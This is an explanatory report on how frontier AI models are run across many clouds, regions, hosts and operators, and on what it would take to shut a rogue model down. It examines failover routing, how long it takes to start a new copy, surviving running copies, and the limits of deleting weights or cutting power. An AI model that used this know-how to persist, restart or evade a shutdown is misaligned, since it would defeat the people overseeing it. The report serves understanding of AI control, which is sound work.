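# Serving frontier AI models from many clouds and regions, and what it would take to shut one down

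## What does it mean to run one model from many places?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable models of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT models. Companies run many identical copies of such a model, in data centers that belong to several cloud companies in several countries. Each question typed into a chat window goes to one of these copies, and the user usually cannot tell which. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), an engineering report on a run of faults in Claude, gives capacity and geographic reach as the reasons for this arrangement. If one data center is lost, requests can also go to another, so the model can keep running.

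A common reassurance about dangerous AI is that frontier models need large data centers, which people can find and close. *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), a Vox article, starts from the old advice to turn a faulty computer off and on again. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying that we "always have something to stop them", but responds that strong systems run across many computers, with "no single plug to pull". If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?*, from the website of a book that argues against building superhuman AI, agrees that today's models sit in corporate data centers but doubts that companies would shut down models that earn them revenue. How well closing data centers would work depends partly on whether companies are willing to do it, and partly on how many places a model runs in and how fast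 it could start up in another.

### Weights, copies and chips

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does its tasks well. The weights are stored in a batch of files that anyone with access can duplicate. Inference means running the finished model. Software loads the weights into the memory of AI chips, takes in a user's text and computes the reply a fragment at a time. In this report, a copy means one complete set of weights loaded on enough chips to answer requests by itself.

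The number of chips this takes depends mostly on the size of the model's file. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish their file sizes, so the best guide is Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning that its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, put the weights online for anyone to download. Moonshot AI's description of the model, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights. Most of them take up four bits each, or half a byte, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the whole download at 1.56 terabytes.

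An H100, an older NVIDIA chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill about twenty of them. Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, used 32 H100s in a test on 28 July 2026, on four servers costing $64 an hour in total. Newer chips have more memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), published by the vLLM inference software project, reports that the model barely fits on one server with eight B300 chips and needs at least 16 chips of the earlier B200 generation. NVIDIA's installation guide, *Kimi K3*, calls for 16 to 32 chips. In the larger set-ups, one group of chips processes the prompts and another generates the answers.

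Somewhat smaller models need less hardware. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) loaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an 805-gigabyte file, on a single four-chip server in a type of rack that holds 72 chips. The only figure for Claude comes from a footnote in Anthropic's postmortem, where the company says its models spread over "tens of chips or more". The closed models of 2026 may well be larger than Kimi K3. Still, these figures all suggest that a model needs a server, a few servers or a rack rather than a whole building.

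Training is different. All the chips in a training run work on the same set of weights. Each chip processes its own share of the text and computes small corrections, and the chips have to pool those corrections before the next step can begin. A run repeats this a great many times, so a slow connection leaves expensive chips idle, and developers prefer to put many thousands of them close together on fast links. SemiAnalysis' *Amazon's AI Resurgence* expects just under a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at the largest campus that Amazon is building for Anthropic. (That is the capacity of a campus, some of which may go to inference, so it is a ceiling on any one training run there and not a measure of one.)

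Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that the sites that could run a model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than those that could have produced it. A developer with millions of users still needs an enormous number of chips for inference, but those chips run many separate copies of the model, which the developer can put wherever it finds power and space.

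### Why the copies can work apart

Inference reads a model's weights without changing them, so copies that start from the same file stay identical however long they run, without exchanging anything. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a trade-off between splitting one set of weights over several chips and duplicating it. Chips that share a set must keep passing partial results to each other, whereas duplicates each handle their own batch of requests without that traffic but take up more memory. Large models need both methods, because each copy is too big for a single chip and must be split before it can be duplicated. *ExaServe* (2026) reports running 128 copies of a 405-billion-parameter model on a single machine, the American supercomputer Aurora. One site can hold hundreds of copies, so the number of copies should be counted separately from the number of sites.

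A long conversation generally doesn't tie a user to one copy of the model, because nothing about the conversation enters the weights. Software resends the earlier messages with each new one, and for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI requires this to include the model's previous reasoning. Any other copy can therefore take over at the next message. Inference software saves intermediate results between turns because, as vLLM explains, the next turn usually begins by replaying the last one. A copy elsewhere may have to compute those results again, and the user might notice a delay. If a copy fails partway through an answer, that answer has to start over.

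Anthropic's faults of August 2025 are a fair natural experiment in whether a fault on one service affects the others. On 25 August the company installed a bad setting on some servers of its own service, which put stray Thai or Chinese characters in answers to a few English questions. Claude on Amazon's and Google's services was not affected. A compiler bug from the same day also stayed on Anthropic's own servers. However, a routing fault that sent ordinary requests to servers meant for very long ones appeared on all three services. In the worst hour it affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service, while the peak was 0.18 percent on Amazon's and less than 0.0004 percent on Google's. Anthropic released a fix for the routing fault on 4 September and finished installing it on its own service and Google's by the 16th, and on Amazon's by the 18th.

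So the copies compute independently but share software. A mistake in that software can reach all of them, and presumably a deliberate instruction can too. The most important shared part for a shutdown is the control system, the central software that decides who may use a model, where requests go and which copies run. *SkyWalker* (2025) describes a small research version, in which users everywhere send requests to one internet address and linked routers in several regions pass them to copies. One central controller checks the health of every router and copy, manages updates and directs recovery after a failure.

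### Developer, host, operator, region, site

Suppose a bank in Germany uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to AI models. Anthropic is the developer because it trained Claude, and Amazon is the host because it owns or leases the data centers where this copy of Claude runs. The bank might choose Amazon's Frankfurt region. A region is a named service area made up of one or more data centers near each other, and a site is a single data center campus. A region can contain several sites, so closing one site does not necessarily close the region.

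The computation may not happen in the region the bank chose. *HACO* (2026) describes two Bedrock settings that spread requests over several regions. One keeps requests within a given geography, and the other lets them run in any of Amazon's commercial regions worldwide. In both cases, Amazon picks the region based on where it has capacity.

The last role is the operator, which runs the inference software and can start or stop it. Outsiders often find this role the hardest to identify. On Bedrock, the operator seems to be Amazon. On Anthropic's own service it is Anthropic, whose engineers install the software, as the bad setting of August 2025 showed. A customer can also be the operator. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a closed model's weights, adapts the model for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a third company's data center. The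 developer's license limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the running system. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 and rents four servers from Hyperstack is in much the same position, except that Moonshot AI may not know they exist.

### How long a new copy takes

Sites that already serve a model hold its weights, so shifting requests between them involves no transfer of the file. A new site does need the file. Assume that it measures 2 terabytes. This is a guess for any closed model, chosen a little above the size of Kimi K3. Two terabytes are 16 trillion bits, and a link that carries 100 gigabits per second moves them in

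16,000 billion bits ÷ 100 billion bits per second = 160 seconds.

At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. For Kimi K3, the figures would be about 125 seconds and 21 minutes. These times are for a link that runs at its full rated speed and carries nothing else, so real transfers take longer.

Then the chips have to load the weights. Zhu and colleagues measured 45 to 67 seconds for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with standard tools, even when the file was already in the server's main memory. They found that nearly all of that time was overhead, because the tools move tens of thousands of small pieces one by one. Their own method, which packs the weights into one block, cut the time to fill several more servers in the same rack from 87 seconds to about a third of a second. That result covers only moving weights within a rack, and starting a service involves more. In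 Hyperstack's test of Kimi K3, it took eleven minutes to get from starting the software to a working service. Adding the time to transfer the assumed file gives a total of very roughly 14 minutes on the fast link and 38 on the slow one.

Those totals leave out testing. Anthropic says that any change to its infrastructure needs validation on every type of chip and every configuration, and its routing repair took two weeks to reach all three services. An operator who cared more about speed than about the quality of the answers could skip most of this testing, but would still need to find suitable free chips, which could easily take longer than moving the file.

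### Four meanings of "shutdown"

People use the word "shutdown" for at least four different outcomes, and what would achieve one of them may do little for another.

| Outcome | What it means | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Users lose access | Nobody outside can send the model a request | Running copies, including any at work on tasks they already have |
| All computation stops | No chip anywhere runs the model | Stored weights, from which an operator can start a new copy |
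| Every stored copy is gone | Nobody has the file any more | The data, code and skill to train a similar model |
| Nobody can restart it | Something blocks every attempt to load and run the weights | Possibly the file itself |

Even the mildest of these can take several steps. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* gives the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. To shut it down, OpenAI would have had to close ChatGPT and several separate services for programmers, across multiple data centers.

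Achieving one of these outcomes does not always achieve the ones before it. In *Just switch it off*, Dahlgren takes "switching off" to mean deleting the weights, and remarks that deleting files is easy enough. But a running copy holds the weights in its chips' memory, so it can continue after someone erases the file from disk. It can also be used to make another copy, since the method of Zhu and colleagues loads the weights onto a new server directly from the chips of a running one. Deletion is final only if it also covers running copies and, for an open-weight model, the copies held by everyone who ever downloaded the file.

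Colgan and colleagues list six escalating responses to an AI system out of control, from monitoring it, through revoking its credentials and having the developer stop the model, to disconnecting a data center from the electricity grid. None of the six erases the model's weights, so a copy that stopped for lack of power could start again when the power came back, unless someone had deleted the file or disabled the chips in the meantime.

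Blocking a restart is the least developed of the four. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, proposed chips that run only with a valid license, according to Axios. In principle, withdrawing the license would stop a model even if a stray copy of its weights survived. The institute says versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against workarounds. It also says countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip had the mechanism.

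In the following sections, the number of sites, companies or countries that a shutdown must reach means the number it must reach to stop all computation, unless the text names another outcome. Outage figures refer to lost access, which is what users and status pages record. Copies that an order to the developer would miss may be running copies or stored weights. These need separate counts because a weights file on a disk in a closed data center is a stored copy but not a running one.

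## Which companies host Claude, GPT and the other frontier models?

Amazon does three jobs for Claude. It rents chips to Anthropic, which uses Amazon's Rainier campus to train and run its models, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. On Bedrock, Amazon itself runs Claude and sells access to it. On a newer service, Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business), Amazon supplies the login, activity log and bill, while Anthropic answers the requests.

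A cloud company's power over a model depends on its role, though announcements tend to describe every arrangement as making the model "available" on the cloud. A company that rents out chips can take away capacity, and one that runs the model can stop the copies it runs. A company that only sells access through a storefront can cut off its own customers, but the copies keep running for everyone else.

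Claude's hosts are easier to trace than those of other closed models because Anthropic had to disclose its large contracts when preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 10 November. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until next year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, so most of what outsiders know about its hosts comes from announcements and press reports.

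### Where customers can buy Claude

Anthropic's own service consists of the Claude app and the Claude API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Claude. Anthropic operates both, but largely on hardware in other companies' data centers. It says it trains and runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs. Someone who has never dealt with Amazon or Google may therefore get an answer from a chip in one of those companies' data centers.

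Amazon almost certainly operates Claude on Bedrock. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Bedrock and the newer service differ in who operates them, and names Anthropic as the operator of the newer one. Amazon is also the "data processor" on Bedrock, a legal term for the company that handles data on a customer's behalf, though that alone wouldn't prove that Amazon starts and stops the software. Amazon still depends on Anthropic for parts of the software, since Anthropic's routing repair of September 2025 had to reach Bedrock too.

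Claude Platform on AWS opened to all customers in May 2026. Customers sign in with their Amazon credentials and pay through their Amazon invoice, but Anthropic processes their data "outside the AWS boundary". InfoQ's *Anthropic Launches Claude Platform on AWS* describes Amazon's part as the authentication and procurement layer. "Outside the AWS boundary" seems to mean outside the systems that Amazon administers, but not necessarily outside its buildings. Anthropic rents many chips from Amazon, and some of these requests could well run on them. Customers can reach the service from most of Amazon's commercial regions but can choose only the United States or "global" for the computation, so a list of the regions where the service is available is a poor guide to where the model runs.

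Google has a similar pair of services. In the older one, Google manages Claude inside its own systems. Anthropic manages the newer one, which was introduced in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026). Anthropic opened it to all customers on 22 October 2026, according to *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (Digital Matters, 2026), an article on a small technology site. Anthropic's documentation describes it as the ordinary Claude API, which customers reach from their Google Cloud accounts.

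Claude became generally available in Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's service for AI models, in June 2026. Microsoft sells access to Claude through Foundry and says the computation takes place in Azure, its cloud, on NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra systems. But Anthropic operates the inference there, processes the data and guarantees the service to customers.

Foundry has a second route, "hosted on Anthropic", for customers who want features or models that Azure doesn't have yet. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* lists only two models on the Azure route at launch, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Haiku 4.5. So not every host runs every version of Claude, and anyone trying to stop a particular version would need a list of the hosts that run it.

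On these descriptions, three companies operate Claude in the large commercial clouds: Anthropic, Amazon and Google. Government and on-premises installations can add others. Mint reports that 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude Platform on AWS opened only in May and its Google counterpart in October, so Amazon and Google probably operated the copies that earned much of that revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to how many copies each company runs.

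### The contracts behind Claude

More companies supply Anthropic with computing capacity than sell access to Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes the contracts in the October filing, and TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* covers the November changes.

Google's contract runs to July 2033 and has the largest minimum, $121.3 billion, up from $114.5 billion two weeks earlier. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is to supply NVIDIA chips for up to $120.5 billion into 2029. Amazon's contract is worth at least $110 billion through April 2036, and Microsoft's between $47.2 billion and $49.2 billion through May 2033. Among smaller cloud companies, Nscale has a contract for up to $44.6 billion and Lambda has one for about $41.3 billion.

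Anthropic also leases or buys equipment. Its leases with Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, total about $161.2 billion in rent, and it expects to spend more than $20 billion on AMD chips, the first of which arrive in 2027. Anthropic put its total data center commitments at $895.4 billion through 2045 in the amended filing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

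These leases make it harder to say who the host is. Under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic is setting up its own data centers, but outside partners secure the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In a separate $63 billion arrangement, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy equipment from Broadcom and lease it to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027. One company could therefore manage a building, a second could legally own the chips, and Anthropic could run the software. The manager could cut the power and Anthropic could stop the software, but the owner of the chips might have no practical way to do either.

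The chips come in four designs, and each needs its own version of the inference software, so a model can't simply move from one to another. Anthropic has built a "proprietary orchestration layer" that assigns jobs to chips across its cloud providers, and says this took years of investment. This single piece of software lets Anthropic use very different data centers, owned by several rival companies, as one pool.

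The variety of chips limits other people more than it limits Anthropic. According to UA.News, Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA thinks leased TPUs would be harder to lease to someone else than NVIDIA chips, because fewer companies use them. By the same logic, someone who stole a model's weights would probably find it easier to run them on NVIDIA chips than on TPUs or Trainium.

### OpenAI after Azure

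For about three years, companies that wanted OpenAI's models from a large cloud provider had to get them from Microsoft. That ended on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s models are now available everywhere* sets out the new terms. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI must still release its models on Azure first, unless Microsoft can't or won't support what they need. Microsoft still receives a fifth of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, now up to a cap, even when the models run on a competitor's cloud.

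The companies also removed a clause under which Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights if OpenAI's board determined that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence. The clause gave the board a contractual way to end Microsoft's right to sell the models, though nobody designed it as an emergency stop. Microsoft's license now runs for a fixed term, whether or not the board makes that determination.

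OpenAI's models appeared on Amazon Bedrock the next day, 28 April. Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* reports that they came as a preview, starting with GPT-5.4. Amazon and OpenAI had already agreed in February to build a joint product for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, so the one-day gap doesn't show how fast a new host can start. The agreement with Microsoft seems to have been the last obstacle.

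Google followed on 21 October with a private preview, open only to selected business customers, of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI presents it as a way for companies in regulated industries to use its models with Google's access controls. Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) reports that Google Cloud processes the requests when programmers connect Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to the service. Google says the models run on its own dedicated infrastructure, but Digital Matters points out that neither company has said who operates the inference software from day to day, or in which regions. This matters because one company can own the machines while another runs the model, as in the Foundry arrangement.

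The table lists the main ways to buy a frontier model through one of the three big clouds. "Operator" entries marked "probably" are inferences from how the cloud company treats similar services.

| Developer and service | Host | Operator | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon | On sale before May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: Claude Platform on AWS | Not stated | Anthropic | May 2026 | InfoQ |
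| Anthropic: Claude on Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | Google | On sale before October 2026 | Gerstenhaber |
| Anthropic: Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Not stated | Anthropic | 22 October 2026 | Digital Matters |
| Anthropic: Claude in Foundry, "hosted on Azure" | Microsoft | Anthropic | June 2026 | Microsoft |
| Anthropic: Claude in Foundry, "hosted on Anthropic" | Not stated | Anthropic | Preview before June 2026 | Anthropic |
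| OpenAI: GPT on Azure | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft | Exclusive until 27 April 2026 | The Next Web |
| OpenAI: GPT on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Probably Amazon | Preview from 28 April 2026 | Axios |
| OpenAI: GPT on Google Cloud | Google | Not stated | Private preview from 21 October 2026 | Digital Matters |

ChatGPT is missing from the table because OpenAI sells it directly. The best clue to where it runs is how much OpenAI pays Microsoft. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis by capefearadvisors, calculates that about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. Cost of revenue is mostly what a company like OpenAI spends on answering its customers' requests, so this suggests that Azure has done most of that work. The figure isn't conclusive, because the payments may include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue as well as rent for chips.

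OpenAI is also buying capacity elsewhere. It has committed to spend $100 billion with Amazon over eight years for two gigawatts of computing power, and $300 billion with Oracle over five years for its Stargate data center project. It also rents from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI chips. These deals are mainly for chips, so a company like Oracle can host OpenAI's models on a very large scale without selling access to them.

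### Developers with their own data centers

Google needs none of these arrangements for its own model, Gemini, because it designs the chips, owns data centers, trains the model and sells access to it. That should make Gemini simpler to stop than Claude in one respect, since a single company could carry out most of the shutdown. But Gemini may run in at least as many buildings.

Google now also claims to be the only one of the largest cloud companies that offers Gemini, Claude and GPT together. Some of its data centers may well hold models from three competing developers. If so, cutting the power to one of them would stop copies of all three developers' models, including models nobody had a complaint about.

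xAI and Meta also rely mostly on their own sites. But SpaceX, xAI's owner, has begun to rent out what it built. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) describes its first large contract with Anthropic, for the Colossus data center, as covering more than 220,000 chips and over 300 megawatts for $1.25 billion a month. A site that one developer built for its own model can thus become a host for a rival's within months. Meta's position is mixed for another reason. It is building very large data centers for its own use, but its open-weight Llama models are also on Bedrock.

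Anthropic is moving partly towards Google's approach by leasing data centers, which it expects to make up a growing share of its capacity. That would reduce its dependence on the big clouds, but it would also add sites, at least at first, because its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft run into the 2030s.

### Announced capacity and capacity in use

The sums in these contracts are mostly promises about the future. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini, or $22.4 billion a year at that rate. Its $895.4 billion of commitments would then last for

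$895.4 billion ÷ $22.4 billion a year ≈ 40 years.

Anthropic plans to take less than forty years, and most of its large supply contracts end by 2036. The forty-year figure reflects how little of the announced capacity was running in mid-2026. SpaceX's contract should reach full capacity in December 2026. Microsoft's minimum commitment started only in November, although Claude was already running on Azure by June. Nscale gets paid only after Anthropic accepts the equipment.

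Some of the capacity may never become available. Lambda failed to secure the lease on a building in time, so either Lambda or Anthropic can cancel $34.9 billion of their $41.3 billion contract. Neither had done so by 10 November, and Anthropic said it didn't currently intend to. A count of hosts based on the October filing would have included a data center that Lambda had no lease for.

Even capacity that is running may not be serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion, or about 27 percent, went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use of Claude took at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic's own use is also inference, so closing every service through which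 customers reach Claude would still leave copies running inside the company.

Few contracts are clearly just for training models or just for serving users. There is good evidence that chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft are used to serve customers, because each company hosts a service that customers can buy. The evidence is weaker for SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda and the Broadcom leases. Anthropic treats its computing capacity as one pool for all its work and hasn't published how it divides the pool, so chips from any of these suppliers could be used to train a model one week and serve users the next. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Amazon. For a shutdown, the cautious assumption is that any site with suitable chips and access to the weights could run the model, whatever the contract was for.

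The chips in a single contract can also run far more copies of a model than are needed to keep it available. If one copy took 32 chips, as in Hyperstack's test of Kimi K3, the 220,000 chips in the first Colossus deal could run almost 6,900 copies. Claude may need more chips per copy, or fewer of a newer type, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact number. Anthropic has so many hosts because it has so many users. Claude would still be running if Anthropic lost all but one host, but Anthropic would have to turn away most of its customers.

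### Why developers use several clouds

The best-documented reason developers buy from several suppliers is the shortage of chips, since no single supplier could deliver enough in time. Anthropic says in its filing that demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* reports that the company was surprised by the growth of its coding and office products and rushed to make deals with SpaceX, Google and others. Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, said in April that OpenAI would gladly take more capacity from Amazon in each of the next few years.

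Developers rent from many companies because of shortage, but they sell through them more because of customers' existing contracts. A large business often commits to spending a certain amount with one cloud company over several years. If it buys Claude or GPT through that cloud, the purchase counts towards the commitment, and the business can keep its existing logins, security controls and invoices. Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, went to Microsoft for AI services specifically because only Azure had OpenAI's models. Customers like this gave Amazon a reason to want OpenAI's models on Bedrock, and gave OpenAI a reason to worry about businesses that would rather stay with Amazon.

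Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic its computing capacity, invest in it, resell its model and compete with it. Anthropic warns investors that the three companies could put their own computing needs first, or learn about its business from what it buys. RTTNews' *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), relying on reports of a leaked version of the filing, said that Anthropic was already struggling to get enough capacity from them because they increasingly saw it as a competitor. A developer whose software runs on four kinds of chip has some bargaining power, because it can take new business elsewhere.

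But the contracts limit that. Anthropic can't cancel its agreements with Amazon or Google unless the supplier commits a serious breach, and it owes the minimum payments whether it uses the chips or not. Either side can cancel the SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027. So if a host with that kind of contract became worried about Claude, it could leave within about three months, which is far too slow for an emergency.

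Reliability is harder to separate from the other motives. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic's Multi-Cloud AI Factory* lists resilience among the advantages of using both Amazon's and Google's chips, alongside flexibility and competitive leverage. Businesses that build products on Claude also care about reliability. But a company that was short of chips and wanted Amazon's and Google's customers would have ended up with several hosts even if no data center ever failed.

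The minimum payments also give a developer a reason to keep its model running. If Anthropic switched Claude off everywhere, it would lose the revenue from Claude and still owe Amazon whatever part of the $110 billion it had not yet spent. Amazon would lose less, since it would have a claim to that money and could offer the idle chips to other customers. Amazon has also invested $13 billion in Anthropic, but its shares carry no votes and it has no board seat, so its direct power over Claude comes from the chips it rents out and the copies it runs on Bedrock.

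## How is a request moved to another site when one fails?

Before software can move a request, it has to notice that a site is full or down and find another that already runs the same model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do this automatically among their own regions for customers who choose that option. Switching to a competitor's cloud usually takes work by the customer or the developer. The cloud companies sell automatic routing mainly as a way to handle busy periods, but a failed region poses much the same problem as a full one because neither can take the request.

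### One request through Amazon Bedrock

An insurance company's software might ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 to summarize a claim by sending a request to Bedrock in us-east-1, Amazon's region in Northern Virginia. Amazon uses the term "source region" for the region where a request enters. The request names an inference profile, which pairs a model with the regions that may run it, rather than a particular site or copy of Claude. *Geographic cross-Region inference*, a page in AWS's customer documentation, uses the American profile for Sonnet 4.5 as its example. Under that profile, a request from us-east-1 can run in us-east-1 itself, us-east-2 in Ohio or us-west-2 in Oregon.

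Bedrock checks that the company has permission to use the profile and the model in all three regions. For security, many companies block regions they don't use. AWS warns that blocking any one destination region will keep the routing from working properly, even if the source region stays accessible. An old rule could therefore disable failover without anyone noticing until they needed it.

Bedrock chooses a region based on each region's load and free capacity, whether the model is available there, and the delay, according to *Unlock global AI inference scalability using new global cross-Region inference*, an AWS blog post about the worldwide version of the service. Bedrock tries the source region first and uses another if it has to.

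If Virginia is full, Bedrock encrypts the prompt and sends it over Amazon's own network to, say, Oregon. A copy of Claude there computes the summary, and Bedrock returns it to the insurer. The price still depends on the source region, Virginia, and the activity log and any stored data stay there. One field in the log records that the computation took place in Oregon. AWS provides this field for customers, but it would also help an investigator find out where Claude was running.

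All of this assumes that Virginia can still accept requests. An inference profile helps when the source region has too few working copies of the model, but the request still has to enter through that region. If the whole region is down, the request may fail before AWS chooses a destination. AWS doesn't explain in these guides what happens then, but Microsoft warns American government customers who use a similar option that an interruption in the primary region affects all the traffic that first went there.

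To guard against this, the insurer's software would have to try again through a different source region, such as Ohio. AWS's sample program specifies only us-east-1 in its code, so a programmer who copied it would have to add another region.

### Fixed lists and worldwide routing

AWS calls the American profile geographic because all its destinations are in one area. Other geographic profiles cover the European Union, Japan and Australia. If AWS lost all three destinations in the American example, it could not reroute requests tied to that profile, even if copies of Claude were idle in Frankfurt.

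A global profile has no such list, so Bedrock can send the request to any commercial region in the world that supports the model. AWS added this option fairly recently. *SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *SkyWalker* paper, still described Bedrock as moving requests only within a continent. According to AWS's *Global cross-Region inference*, customers can now send requests from more than 20 source regions and pay about 10 percent less than with a geographic profile. The lower price gives customers with no legal restrictions a reason to choose worldwide routing even if they never think about failures.

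Customers have less control over where global requests go than over where geographic ones go. With a geographic profile, a company has to permit each destination by name. A global request carries the region "unspecified", so a rule that blocks Oregon by name doesn't stop Bedrock from using Oregon. The company can forbid global routing altogether, but the usual region rules don't let it exclude just one country. Bedrock can also use regions the customer never switched on in its account. Neither kind of profile works with Provisioned Throughput, Amazon's option for reserving capacity in advance, so customers who use that option don't get this form of failover.

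Microsoft offers a similar choice for the models it sells on Azure, including OpenAI's. A global deployment sends each request to an available data center anywhere in Azure's network. A data zone deployment keeps requests within the United States, the European Union or Asia Pacific, according to Microsoft documentation quoted by Timewell, a Japanese website. Within the zone, Microsoft sends each request to the data center with the best availability, while stored data stays in the geography the customer chose. Customers can also limit processing to a single geography, though Microsoft may still move requests between regions inside it. New models arrive on global deployments first, according to Microsoft.

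Google's counterpart is a global endpoint, an internet address that doesn't belong to any one region. *HACO* groups Google's Vertex AI platform with Bedrock and Azure as services that move requests between regions dynamically. As with a global profile on Bedrock, the host chooses the region. The endpoint might also avoid the weakness of a single source region, depending on how Google has built the entry point.

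This routing works much the same whatever the reason a region stops responding. If a government closed a data center in Virginia, or Amazon removed Claude from that region, Bedrock could send requests to other regions, just as it does when demand is high. To prevent that, someone would have to change the profile or withdraw the model from the other regions as well.

### Switching between clouds

An inference profile covers only Amazon's regions. To switch from Claude on Bedrock to Claude on Google Cloud, a customer needs a second account, with its own login, contract and model names, and software called a gateway. The gateway receives requests from the customer's application, sends them to the preferred service, and tries the second if the first returns an error or takes too long.

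The customer has to set up a backup site in advance. Both Amazon and Microsoft limit how much a customer can send per minute, so a backup account that normally handles a few test requests may have too low a limit for an emergency. Even setting up a second region within the same cloud can take some work. Microsoft's *Enterprise trust in Azure OpenAI Service strengthened with Data Zones* acknowledges that Azure customers used to have to manage several resources and route traffic between them. In 2025, Microsoft still advised customers with high reliability needs to set up a second Azure OpenAI resource in another region.

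A gateway can also switch to a different model, for example from Claude to GPT. The customer's application then keeps working even if Claude is down everywhere. A business that reports getting through an outage may therefore only have switched to another supplier.

A developer can do this work for customers who use its own service. Anthropic's orchestration software already assigns jobs across clouds, so it could presumably also reroute requests from the Claude app when a cloud fails. Because users wouldn't see the switch, outsiders can't easily tell how much of it is automatic.

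| Move | Who makes it | Is it automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| To another copy in the same region | Operator | Usually |
| To another region in a Bedrock profile | Amazon | Yes, if the customer uses the profile and the source region still accepts requests |
| To another data center in an Azure global or data zone deployment | Microsoft | Yes, but a failure in the primary region can affect data zone traffic |
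| To a second source region on Bedrock or a second Azure resource | Customer | Only if the customer's software includes the switch |
| To another company's cloud | Customer's gateway, or the developer on its own service | Only if the customer or developer has prepared it |

### What a move costs

Sending a request to a more distant site adds relatively little to a language model's response time. *KVCompass* (Ling, Fang and Qian, 2026) measured one-way delays of 126 to 160 milliseconds between the United States, Europe and Asia over the public internet. That would be a large addition for an ordinary web page, because, as Xia and colleagues point out, a web server often needs only a few tens of milliseconds per request. This is why companies serve web pages from the nearest region. A language model can take seconds or tens of seconds, so users would notice an extra fifth of a second mainly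 as a slightly longer wait for the first word.

A moved request can also lose access to the key-value cache, where inference software saves intermediate results from earlier requests. Each region normally has its own cache, so the new region often has to process the whole prompt again.

For one user this is a small nuisance. Ling and colleagues used a small model with 8 billion weights, whose chips needed 0.085 milliseconds to process each token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. A conversation of 6,000 tokens would take

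6,000 × 0.085 ms = 510 ms.

A frontier model does far more computation per token, though it also runs on more and faster chips.

For the operator, the lost cache is a bigger problem, because it adds work just when a failure has made chips scarce. In a simulation by Ling and colleagues, reusing cached text cut the average work of processing prompts by 42 percent, which let the same machines take about 65 percent more requests before long queues formed. Sites that take over from a failed one don't have cached text for the conversations they inherit, so at first they can probably handle fewer requests than usual.

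Operators can keep backups of the cache. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) describes a system that copies each request's cache to other machines in the same group while the model is still working. If a machine fails, another continues from the backup. When memory runs short, the system discards the backups and reprocesses the text if necessary, so this protection is weakest when the remaining machines are busiest. A single cache entry can take up hundreds of megabytes, so Ling and colleagues send only the much smaller text between regions and let the new region process it again.

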